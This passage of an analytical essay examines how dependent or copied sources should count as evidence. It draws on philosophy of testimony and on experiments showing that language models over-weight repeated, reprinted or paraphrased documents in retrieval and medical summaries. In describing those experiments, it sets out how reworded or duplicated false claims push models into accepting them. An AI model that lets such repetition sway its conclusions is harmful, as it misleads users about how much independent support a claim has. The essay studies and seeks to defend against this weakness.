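Under these assumptions, the smaller group can be more likely to be right. If three people repeat one source and two independent sources contradict it, the claim has a probability of only 0.35. Similarly, Goldman would not tell a novice to favour creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

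### Followers who would notice a mistake

In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), Jennifer Lackey argues that a dependent belief can still be evidence. Barnett illustrates her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad double-checks it, or at least considers whether Beth is good at logic, Lackey calls his reliance autonomous and counts his agreement as extra support. If he copies without thinking, his belief is irrational, which she thinks is reason enough to ignore it. On her view, neither case requires a special principle about dependence.

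Lackey is right about Chad's double-checking, and Goldman's formula shows how much it strengthens the evidence. Suppose an editor rings the council before reprinting the £40,000 claim. She never rejects a true claim and catches half of the false ones, so the second bracket is 1/0.5, or 2. If the original source is right 65 percent of the time, her decision to print raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.65 to 0.79. A second, independent source that is also right 65 percent of the time would raise it to only 0.775. An editor who catches one false claim in ten would raise it from 0.65 to 0.67.

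So a good checker can add more than another witness, but her value depends on the mistakes she would have caught, not on her effort. As Barnett points out, a student who double-checks every copied answer and never changes one adds nothing. Goldman is closer to Lackey on this point than he appears, because he had also allowed for checkers. He describes a person who hears an expert's reasons, thinks of objections the expert missed, answers them and then agrees.

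Her other claim, that irrationality explains all the worthless cases, is less convincing. In Barnett's counterexample, there are two ways to tell a chicken's sex, one from its head movements and one from its strut. Each is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody can misapply either. Dawn uses the first method and judges a chicken to be female. Millions of others use the second and judge it to be male. They are all rational and may never have met, yet an onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely, because once one person has applied the strut method, everyone else who uses it is certain to agree.

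Barnett concludes that dependence is determined by what someone could have predicted in advance, whether or not anybody copied. If one person was certain to agree with another, their two opinions count as one. Six accountants who never spoke to each other but used the same faulty spreadsheet would therefore count as one source.

### Followers who chose their guru

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and argues that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe Coady's example of a weather forecaster whose predictions sensible people accept. These people can't forecast the weather, so they would repeat a wrong prediction as readily as a right one. But they know the forecaster's record, so their trust gives a newcomer a reason to trust him too. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book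 *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive. Coady calls the ability to recognize experts "meta-expertise", and in the book he applies the idea to climate scientists who rely on a few colleagues' work.

Suppose a newcomer thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 80 percent of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50 percent of the time. The forecast then has a 65 percent chance of being right. A neighbour always repeats a good forecaster's predictions but repeats a guesser's only half the time. When she repeats this one, the odds that the forecaster is good rise from even to 2 to 1, and the chance that the forecast is right rises to 70 percent.

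Coady is therefore right that someone who could never spot a bad forecast can still add evidence. But the example satisfies Goldman's inequality, so it is not an exception to his condition. A correct forecast is more likely to have come from a good forecaster, and the neighbour is more likely to repeat a good forecaster. With these numbers, she repeats 81 percent of the correct forecasts and 64 percent of the wrong ones.

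This kind of support also can't raise the probability above 0.80, because any number of neighbours can only convince the newcomer that the forecaster is good. If the newcomer already knows the forecaster's record, the neighbours add nothing. Barnett separates a follower's opinion of the source from the follower's copied answer by supposing that Chad assesses Beth's ability and then misses the exam through illness. His good opinion of her still supports her answer, and copying it would have added no further support.

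Coady extends his argument to rumours, claiming that belief in a rumour normally becomes more warranted as the rumour spreads, because people tend not to pass on stories they find implausible. Alexandra objects that people judge plausibility by what they already believe, so a false story that suits a group's prejudices will spread easily. His example is the blood libel against Jews in medieval Europe. Workplace rumours, by contrast, tend to be accurate and to become more so over time, because colleagues have a stake in the truth, some have relevant information, and they know who is unreliable. The number of people who repeat a story is therefore evidence for it only where a false story would have had trouble spreading.

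### Partly independent sources

Most sources are only partly independent of each other. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give the example of two doctors who agree on a diagnosis. They may have used the same test results, talked to each other or had similar training. Any of these would make their reports correlate, but each has different consequences when circumstances change. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four meanings of "independent opinions" and argue that the right one depends on how people form their opinions and what evidence they share.

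For numerical estimates, a simple formula covers the range between copies and independent sources. If k estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r, then

effective number of sources = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

When the correlation r is 0, k estimates are equivalent to k independent ones, and when r is 1, they are equivalent to one. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. As k grows, this number approaches 1/r, which is 2 here, but never exceeds it.

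The ceiling exists because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between estimates. Suppose ten accountants estimate the library saving, each with a typical error of £10,000, and half of the variance comes from one wrong heating bill that they all used. If their errors were independent, the average would have a typical error of about £3,200. With the shared bill, it is about £7,400, and adding accountants can't bring it below about £7,100. Checking the bill would improve the estimate more than hiring an eleventh accountant.

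*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that the formula is exact when errors follow a normal distribution and every pair has the same correlation. Survey statisticians have long used it for samples of people who resemble their neighbours. It applies only roughly to yes-or-no reports. For ten reports that are each right 65 percent of the time, with r at 0.5, it gives an estimate of about 0.755 for the probability that the claim is true, far below the 0.998 for ten independent reports.

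Dependence can also make agreement more valuable. Barnett considers two students who are each right five times in six. If one always copies the other, the answer they agree on has a 0.83 probability of being right, and if they work independently, the probability is 0.96. But if their strengths complement each other so that they never make the same mistake, any answer they agree on must be right. Pilditch and colleagues describe a related case in which a second positive result from the same measuring device can be stronger evidence than one from a different device, if there was serious doubt about whether the first device worked at all. A summarizer that discounts agreement whenever sources seem connected would get such cases wrong, though they are surely rarer than copying.

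### How well people discount dependent reports

People often fail to make these adjustments. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked participants to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated signals. One group saw four independent signals. The other saw the first signal and three reports, each averaging the first signal with one of the others. Participants knew how the reports were calculated, so they could work out the original signals.

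Suppose the four signals were 100, 60, 60 and 60, which average 70. The second group would see 100, 80, 80 and 80, which average 85. A participant who averages those figures gives the first signal far too much weight. Many participants made this kind of error, while others corrected for the overlap. Most had the mathematical skill to correct for it, and drawing their attention to the underlying signals changed their estimates substantially, so the main difficulty seems to be noticing the problem.

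*Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* (2003), by Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel, presents a mathematical model of what happens when the error continues over many conversations. In the model, people repeatedly average their opinions with those of the people they listen to, and treat what they hear each time as new information. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal are equally well informed, and Ann talks to both of the others but they don't talk to each other. The first round of averaging is sensible, but in the second, Ann hears her own opinion coming back through Bob and Cal and counts it again. If everyone keeps averaging with equal weights, they end up agreeing on an average that gives Ann's original opinion 43 percent of the weight and each of the others' 29 percent. Ann has more influence only because she talks to both of the others.

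In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil tested the newspaper case more directly. Participants read articles that supported a conclusion and drew either on different primary sources or all on the same one. Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in the conclusion either way, even when they had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

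Pilditch and colleagues report that people judge some kinds of dependence between sources better than others. In experiments, people were fairly accurate about the effect of shared backgrounds but poor at seeing that shared evidence makes reports redundant. They also failed to recognize when dependent sources are more informative than independent ones. Human judgments are therefore an unreliable standard for a summarizer, and a model trained to please human raters might learn the same mistakes.

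### Many agents, one document

Software can now produce the equivalent of the guru's followers on demand, for example by sending one document to sixteen AI agents and collecting sixteen differently worded reports. Bara adapts the idea of a Sybil attack, in which one participant creates many false identities. He calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the question for someone who already has the earlier reports. In symbols, I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, where I(Θ; Z | R) is the amount of information the new report Z adds about the true answer Θ, given the earlier reports R. The definition covers honest repetition as well as attacks.

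Bara proves that no rule using only the text of the reports can always make the right adjustment. Suppose two reports agree, and each is right 70 percent of the time. The probability that they are right is 0.700 if one is a copy of the other and 0.845 if they are independent. The reports look the same in both cases, so any single answer must be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could treat experts as independent unless there was evidence against it. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often pick up ideas from the same third person, so independence is a poor default. His reply seems even stronger for web pages or AI agents, where copying takes almost no effort.

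Bara then ran an experiment with one small language model, which read short invented memos about a company's revenue. Each memo gave three figures, two of them indirectly, and the model had to combine them into a total. A memo could be wrong about the true revenue, and the model could misread it. Bara used two formulas to pool the model's estimates. The naive formula treated all the estimates as independent, while the source-aware one accounted for which memo each came from. Bara checked how often each formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true revenue. Because the formulas rather than the model pooled the estimates, the experiment doesn't show how a language model would weigh partly dependent reports.

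With one report, the naive formula's intervals contained the truth 94 percent of the time. With sixteen reports from one memo, that rate fell to 40 percent, compared with 86 percent for the source-aware formula. With thirty-two reports, the naive rate was 26.3 percent. The naive intervals kept shrinking as if each report were new evidence, while the estimates hardly improved. When sixteen reports came from sixteen separate memos, the rate was 92.7 percent for both formulas, so the naive formula's failure came from the shared source rather than the number of reports.

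The source-aware formula's coverage still fell short of 95 percent because the formula assumed that the model's errors were independent from one reading of a memo to the next, when they had a correlation of about 0.72. Combined with the errors in the memos, this puts r at roughly 0.81 in the formula for effective sources, so even an unlimited number of readings would be worth only about 1.2 independent reports. An adjusted formula brought coverage to between 94.0 and 95.3 percent for every number of reports. Bara added the adjustment after seeing the simpler version fail, but he estimated the correlation from separate data.

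He also tested a common shortcut, grouping reports with similar wording and counting each group once. He varied the wording of the explanations attached to four reports separately from the number of memos behind them. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while going from one memo to four changed it by 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. No similarity threshold worked. Each one either merged at least 84.6 percent of the pairs of reports that came from different memos or separated at least that share of the pairs that came from the same memo. The wording was deliberately misleading, so the test doesn't show how often the shortcut fails in ordinary use.

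## Repeated claims in retrieved documents

In Bara's experiment, a formula pooled the reports. In most retrieval systems, the software puts several passages in the context, some of which may be copies of others, and the model has to pool them itself. Experiments on how copies affect the model's answer seem to conflict. In some, a second copy changed the answer, while in others five copies made no difference.

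### A government table against a repeated post

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 14 August 1987 and the other as 15 October 1986. Every person, building and product in the 7,440 pairs was fictional, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. A header attributed each table to an invented source, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights or a social media user called @AthleticStub3286. The model had to answer A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each letter.

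A model might favour one date, or whichever table comes first, regardless of the source. Schuster and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders and measured how much the probabilities changed when they named the sources:

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

When each side had one table, 11 of the 13 models preferred government bodies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. Government bodies ranked highest overall. The researchers then strengthened the social media side against the government in three ways. The last column shows the average change in the models' preference, in percentage points, compared with one table from one user.

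| Support for the social media answer | Users | Copies of the table | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table with two users in its header | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| The same user's table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |
| The same table from two different users | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |

All the models favoured the social media answer whenever the table appeared twice, but they still preferred the government answer when the table appeared once under two names.

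Earlier experiments had found that models side with the majority, but a second source usually brings a second piece of text, so those experiments could not tell which of the two mattered. Here, a second user without more text moved the models by about 6 points, and more text without a second user moved them by 30. Most of what looked like respect for a majority was therefore a response to repeated text. (The figures are averages of absolute changes, so adding or subtracting them gives only a rough guide.)

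A careful reader would have done nearly the opposite, ignoring the repeated table and giving some weight to a second user who had looked up the date herself. Her agreement is equally good evidence whether her name has its own table or shares a header. A name in a header is easier to overlook than a whole table, which may explain part of the gap. But the models did use the headers, since a single government name was enough to make them prefer a table when neither was repeated.

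Models also generally favored a table that appeared twice with no source over one that appeared once with a named source. The effect of repetition was even stronger when neither table had a source, so the credibility of a named source partly offset it.

The researchers then told the models to identify the sources behind each option, assess their credibility, and remember that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This reduced the effect of repetition, and generally reduced it more than the effect of two users with a table each, as it should. But only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to the preferences it had shown without repetition. A version that mentioned credibility but not repetition worked almost as well. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that a similar instruction, to count each source once, can also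 weaken evidence that is not a copy. Fine-tuning, together with a prompt about credibility, worked considerably better in the one small model that the researchers trained.

### Paraphrases against different web pages

People who want to sway a model can easily reword a claim instead of copying it. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested this with GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" It also has 15,058 paragraphs from web searches, about nine per question, each labeled with the answer it supports.

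Naphade first recorded each model's answer without any documents, then gave the model up to ten paragraphs that all argued for the opposite answer. In one condition the paragraphs came from different pages, and in the other they were rewordings of a single paragraph. For a random subset of 200 questions, the table shows how often the answer flipped and, when it did, how many paragraphs it took on average.

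| Model | Flipped by different pages | Flipped by paraphrases | Paragraphs needed, different pages | Paragraphs needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers than different pages did in every model, by 6 to 12 percentage points, but needed more paragraphs to do so. In Naphade's curves for Llama-3.1-70B, different pages flipped more answers when the context held one or two paragraphs, and paraphrases overtook them as the context filled up.

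The averages in the last two columns exaggerate the difference in speed. They include only the answers that flipped, and the extra answers that paraphrases flipped were probably harder to flip, which would raise the average for paraphrases. It is also odd that different pages lead early, because a single paragraph can't be more diverse than another. Any gap at that point must come from the rewording or the choice of paragraph.

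Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus, much as people do in the illusory truth effect. That may be right, but the experiment gave the models little information for telling the two apart. Naphade removed web addresses and publication dates, so only the text could show that two paragraphs came from different authors. The paragraphs also varied in quality, and the labelling models rated three quarters of them as weak. For a question about whether diamond mining helps local economies, one of the sample paragraphs supporting "no" is just a bibliographic reference to an article about mining and rice farming. Ten pages will often include a few paragraphs like that, while ten rewordings of a clear argument will all be clear. But rewordings of a poor paragraph will all be poor, so uneven quality doesn't obviously favour the paraphrases overall.

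In another test, the context started with one paragraph on each side before Naphade added more, and flip rates were substantially lower. In Llama-3.1-70B, the effect of extra paraphrases faded sooner than that of extra pages, though in smaller models paraphrases still had the larger effect in some cases. Naphade suggests that retrieval systems should look for dissenting documents. This seems sensible for questions like those in GroupQA, but for a settled question it could give a fringe view half the context.

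### When every document supports the same answer

Copies had much less effect in an experiment by Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), reported in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). The researchers asked four models smaller than GPT-4o about fictional events, and the models got at most 4 percent of the questions right without documents. They gave each model one document, up to five copies of it, up to five paraphrases of it, or up to five documents of different kinds (a news story, a blog post, an encyclopedia article, a corporate document and a social media post). Every document supported the correct answer, and the researchers had checked that GPT-4o could answer from each one alone. The table gives the percentage of 1,900 questions that each model answered correctly.

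| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five different documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 |

Five different documents beat five copies by 12 to 25 percentage points, a relative improvement of 17 to 47 percent. Copies and paraphrases usually made no significant difference. The exceptions were small, such as a gain of about 3.5 points when the smallest model received paraphrases and a loss of about 3 points when Llama-3.2-3B received five copies.

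Ross and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of documents. To check that it did not come from an extra document containing the exact words of the answer, they looked at 252 questions where no document did. On these, Llama-3.1-8B got 41.7 percent right with one document, 42.9 percent with five copies and 64.7 percent with five different documents.

Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that some kinds of document are much easier to use. Llama-3.1-8B got 84.6 percent right with a single encyclopedia article and 61.9 percent with a single social media post. Every set of five different documents included an encyclopedia article, the easiest kind. Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with one encyclopedia article (82.4 percent) than with all five documents (80.1 percent). The single-article figures come from a somewhat different set of questions, so this comparison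 is rough, but it suggests that the extra documents helped mainly by stating the answer more clearly, rather than by confirming it.

Rewording can have the opposite effect. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 72.6 to 66.9 percent when a single paraphrase replaced the original document. If Naphade's paraphrases lost clarity in the same way, that could explain why they started slowly.

Jain and Vedam found that duplicating a passage left Qwen-3 8B's accuracy unchanged, and this largely held for GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. On 100 questions, GPT-5.2 got 69 percent right originally and 67 percent with the duplicate, a difference well within chance. When the researchers removed the passage, it got 48 percent right.

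Jain and Vedam measured how much the duplicate changed the models' use of evidence with a single score that combines changes in the passages the models reported using, their answers and their stated confidence. A score of zero means that nothing changed. Adding a duplicate scored about 0.07 for both models, while removing the passage scored 0.63 for Qwen and 0.53 for GPT-5.2. In one case, where Qwen had to choose between the musicians Badly Drawn Boy and Wolf Alice, duplicating a passage lowered its stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, though its answer stayed correct.

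A summarizer with the same tendency might reach the same conclusion but cite different sources. However, models are poor at reporting what influenced them. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which paragraph mattered most to its answer, it picked the right one for only 26 percent of questions, compared with about 11 percent for guessing. The change that Jain and Vedam measured may therefore be partly a change in the models' reports about their evidence.

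### Finding an answer and accepting a claim

Ross and colleagues point out that *Whose Facts Win?* had two competing claims, so repetition could act as a tiebreaker. The documents Ross and colleagues used all supported one answer, so there were no competing claims for repetition to decide between. GroupQA fits this explanation if the model's original answer counts as a competing claim.

The explanation needs some adjustment, because copies can also persuade models when no document disagrees. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four models whether each of 80 false claims about invented people was true. Without a supporting report, the models accepted at most 1 percent of the claims. The table shows the percentage they accepted when given supporting reports from invented news outlets.

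| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three rewordings, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 0 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 62 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 61 | 100 |

Three copies from different outlets greatly increased the two smaller models' acceptance rates. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost every claim after one report. With ten copies, however, the acceptance rate fell to 44 percent for Llama and 50 percent for phi4.

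The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they had little evidence besides the reports. A single report from an unknown outlet is some reason to believe a harmless claim, so accepting it isn't necessarily a mistake, but becoming much more confident after two reprints is.

Whether the model has to decide if a claim is true separates these results better than whether the documents disagree. Ross and colleagues told their models to answer from the documents, so the models had little reason to doubt the documents, and most errors were presumably failures to find or understand the answer. A second copy doesn't help, since a model that misread the first will probably misread the second. Metales and colleagues asked the models to accept or reject a claim, and "false" was a possible answer even though no document argued for it. *Whose Facts Win?* and GroupQA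 also required a choice between two answers, and copies affected the choice in all three studies.

This still doesn't predict how a particular model will respond. Schuster and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B, like the other models they tested, favoured a table that one user had posted twice. In Metales and colleagues' experiment, the same model accepted none of the 80 claims when all three copies came from one outlet. It seemed to respond to repeated text in one task and to the number of outlets in the other.

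The model's existing beliefs matter too. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe how a model's answer changes when it receives a suggestion from a tool, a document or a user:

log odds after = w × log odds before + push from the evidence

For an ideally rational reader, w is 1. Kawada and Kellis measured values between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems, so models gave their own earlier view too little weight. Suppose a model favours "no" by 9 to 1 and reads a document that should multiply the odds of "yes" by 4. It should still favour "no" by 9 to 4. With w at 0.5, the original odds shrink to 3 to 1, and the model ends up favouring "yes" by 4 to 3.

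If the formula also holds for disputed questions, it helps explain why one or two paragraphs were often enough in GroupQA. It also implies that a false claim is most likely to succeed when the model already rates it as fairly likely. Kawada and Kellis found that several suggestions together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, so a copy should usually add less than the original did. They also found that the same evidence can help a weaker model and harm a stronger one, because the stronger model was already right more often.

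### Open disagreement and repeated routes

If repetition works as a tiebreaker, it should have its strongest effect when two documents explicitly contradict each other and are otherwise equal. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with evidence arranged as a network of linked nodes. A model can reach the same study through several nodes, such as its results, its conclusion and a table entry.

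In the basic condition, one study supported an invented claim and another refuted it, with one route to each. The correct verdict was "mixed". The researchers then added four more routes to the supporting study, which should not change the verdict because there were still only two studies. For comparison, they built a version with five separate supporting studies and one refuting study, where the correct verdict was "support". They also built versions with the supporting and refuting sides swapped.

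Qwen3-1.7B answered "support" 69 percentage points more often when given the extra routes to one supporting study. The verdicts of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini barely changed. But Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini also estimated how likely the claim was to be true, and those estimates rose by 4.7 and 5.5 points. Copies can therefore make a model more confident without changing its verdict, and a test that records only verdicts would not detect this.

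So open disagreement doesn't make every model vulnerable to repetition. One possible reason is that the models could answer "mixed" instead of choosing a side. Another is that having both sides in the context made them more careful, as it seems to have done for Llama-3.1-70B in GroupQA.

Repetition had a larger effect when the models had to explore the network themselves, with at most six moves. The extra routes led all four models to spend a larger share of their moves revisiting evidence. Each model's accuracy rose or fell with the share of the two studies it found. GPT-5-mini's share fell by 31 percentage points and its accuracy by 62 points. Missing one of the two studies in about an additional 62 percent of runs would produce that drop in share. Qwen3-8B found more of the evidence with the extra routes, and its accuracy rose by 30 points. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to avoid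 revisits, with mixed results.

Ordinary retrieval carries a similar risk when copies fill most of the context. A model could correctly weigh everything it reads and still give a one-sided answer, because the context contained nothing from the other side.

### Stronger models, more options and reasoning

None of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026, and many used models small enough to run on one computer. Stronger models resisted repetition better in several tests. For example, when Metales and colleagues added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, while phi4 still accepted 82 percent and Llama 3.2 accepted 74 percent. A table listing the same original source for each report had nearly the same effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without instructions for using it.

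Rewording the reports weakened this protection. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when given three differently worded reports, and still accepted 36 percent when a note said they were rewrites of one story. These results show that the model can use information about sources when it has it. But retrieved web pages seldom come with such a note, and the results don't show that the model can work out for itself which pages are copies.

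Most of the experiments also forced a choice. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which was the sensible response to two equally plausible tables. Most models rarely used it, and their preferences among sources persisted. However, the test didn't include repetition, so it doesn't show whether the option would reduce the effect of copies.

Metales and colleagues tested this more directly by allowing the answer "unsure". With one report, phi4 called 33 percent of the false claims true and was unsure about the rest. With three copies, it called 96 percent true. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 11 to 59 percent, a larger increase than when it had to choose between true and false. Allowing "unsure" made Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not phi4, much more cautious about a single report, and the copies removed much of that caution.

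There is less evidence on the effect of reasoning. *Whose Facts Win?* read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so the model could not reason first. Metales and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens and set Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning allowance to the minimum. Naphade asked for step-by-step reasoning, which changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But he asked after the model had already answered, when defending the answer may have been easier than reconsidering it. A model might do better if it listed its sources and checked for copies before answering, but these experiments don't test that.

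They also don't test summaries. A model summarizing the library documents can accurately report that six newspapers carried the council's estimate of a £40,000 saving, without judging whether the estimate is right. To do this, it has to notice that the six stories share a source and keep that information in the summary.

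## Two reports of one study

A second paper about a medical trial usually adds information, unlike a newspaper's reprint of a press release. Researchers often publish a trial's main result first and later papers on side effects, particular groups of patients or longer follow-up. Each paper has new figures, but all the papers describe the same patients. If the treatment group happened to include more people who would have recovered anyway, every paper has that flaw.

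In the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, the unit of interest is the study rather than the report, according to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers should link all the reports of one study and keep the useful information from each. Three papers from one trial then count as one trial, though a reviewer might take the main result from the first and the side effects from the third.

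### The migraine trials

Krishna and colleagues tested whether language models make the same distinction. One case used the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency more than a placebo in adults with episodic migraine. The starting evidence was the main report of the STRIVE trial. The researchers had two papers they could add: a later analysis of the STRIVE data, and the main report of ARISE, a separate trial of the same drug.

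They gave the models two tasks in separate calls, so neither answer could influence the other. In the first, they gave the model both papers and asked it to pick the one that added independent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked ARISE in 10 of 10 calls, five with each order of the papers. In the second, they gave the model the STRIVE report with only one added paper and asked it to judge how well the evidence supported the claim. The model could also mark the added paper as independent corroboration, and GPT-5.5 did so for the later STRIVE paper in 5 of 5 calls.

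GPT-5.5 made the same mistake in every call for two other cases, on asthma and kidney disease. It made this mistake only when new text described patients already covered in earlier text. Across nine cases, when the researchers added an exact copy or nothing at all, it classified the result as a duplicate or no change in all 45 calls.

Some of the gap between the two tasks may come from their wording. The first prompt states that a follow-up or subgroup analysis of the same study is not independent. The second doesn't define independence, so a model could reasonably take "independent corroboration" to mean a separate publication. In the kidney case, GPT-5.5 stopped making the mistake when the researchers added a general rule that reports from one trial can add detail but not corroboration. This makes the error look easier to fix, but people who ask for a summary of medical papers seldom define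 independence.

The mistake may not change whether the model accepts the claim about erenumab, because one good trial may be enough to support it. It matters more in a summary, where "two independent trials found" and "one trial, reported twice, found" give readers very different reasons for confidence.

### Telling the model to group by study

In two later cases, on early HIV treatment and on a lung cancer treatment, Krishna and colleagues tried a stronger remedy, a prompt that showed study identifiers and told the model to group the reports by trial before judging them. In both cases, GPT-5.5's errors fell from 4 in 5 calls to 0 in 5. It still counted the independent trial as independent every time, so the instruction didn't simply make it less likely to call anything independent.

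Smaller models responded less consistently. Ministral 3 8B went from 5 errors in 5 calls to none in the lung cancer case, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B still made the error in every call in both cases. Qwen3-4B had correctly identified the independent trial in all its recognition calls, so it failed to follow an explicit instruction about the trials even though it could tell them apart. Gemma's choice of trial depended on which paper came first, so it may never have recognized the relationship between the papers.

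Another case, on septic shock, shows that GPT-5.5 could classify passages without relying on similar wording. One passage came from the original trial but shared few words with the first report, while another came from a separate trial but shared many. With the rule about trials in the prompt, GPT-5.5 classified these and two easier passages correctly in all 20 calls. Bara's shortcut of grouping reports by wording would probably get the two difficult passages wrong.

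The study has only 14 clinical cases, which the researchers chose for their clear contrasts, and only five isolate the question of whether two papers share a trial. Each model answered consistently when given the same prompt again, so GPT-5.5's 15 errors in 15 calls are closer to three independent observations than to 15. That is enough to establish that the error happens, but not to estimate how often it would happen in ordinary medical summaries.

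### Recognizing a cue and using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) studied the same gap in *What Counts as Evidence?*, using 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In one scenario, a trusted record gives a binder's location at 10 a.m., and later messages relay what people observed at another time. The model has to choose which of two cabinets the evidence favours as the binder's location at 2 p.m.

In separate calls, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model had understood the evidence, for example whether it could tell if two messages relayed the same observation. To measure whether the model used a fact, they changed only that fact and checked how often the final choice changed. The final choices have no correct answer, because the scenario doesn't verify where the binder was at 2 p.m.

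The source reliability results show that a model can recognize which source is more reliable without using that information in its choices. Two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier cases, and the other in four. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the better source more than 99 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the two track records, GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time, but Qwen3.8-27B never did.

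To test repeated reports, the researchers built a sequence that changes one thing at a time. First, one messenger relays an observation. Then the same messenger repeats it, a second messenger relays it too, and finally the second messenger relays a separate observation instead. The table shows how many percentage points each change shifted the share of calls in which a model chose one particular answer. The last column comes from another test, which compared separate observations with shared ones under eight combinations of conditions. All figures are for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

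| Model | Same messenger repeats | Second messenger relays | Separate observation | Separate observations, eight-condition test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 0.4 |

Every model in the table correctly identified which messages shared an observation at least 97 percent of the time. A reader who used that knowledge well would ignore the first two changes and respond only to the third. GPT-5.4 came closest to doing this. For Claude Opus 4.7, the repeat and the relay together had an effect of 27 points, the same as a separate observation. Repetition moved GPT-6 Sol in the opposite direction from new evidence.

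The last column is harder to interpret because a low score there isn't necessarily bad. In that test, both sources had the same track record, either seven out of eight or four out of eight. With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time is no better than guessing, so a second one adds no information. A second source that is right seven times in eight should make a model more confident, but if the model started undecided, it shouldn't change which cabinet the model picks.

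GPT-6 Sol's choices fit this reasoning, since the track records alone shifted them by 94.3 points and left little room for any other effect. GPT-5.4's score of 70.2 looks less impressive by the same reasoning. It averages the effect of independence over good and bad sources, and no effect can exceed 100 points, so independence must have shifted GPT-5.4's choices by at least 40 points even when the sources were no better than chance and their independence deserved no weight.

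Zhang and colleagues also tested three Qwen models with an added rule instructing them to consider reliability, quality, independence and timing, and not to treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent corroboration. In each model, a separate observation had an effect about 19 to 22 points larger with the rule than with a prompt that listed the same facts without it. The effect of a second messenger relaying the same observation hardly changed, going from 12.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B, so the rule did not make the models discount relayed reports.

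### Sources that are partly wrong together

These two studies treat reports as either sharing a source or not. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* measures what happens when reports partly share a source, using a set-up that has an exact right answer.

Suppose a council press officer reads the library budget and dictates the result to three clerks. If the officer misreads the budget, all three notes will probably be wrong, but if one clerk mishears, only that note is wrong. Three notes from one officer are therefore as good as three independent reports if only the clerks make mistakes, but no better than a single note if only the officer does.

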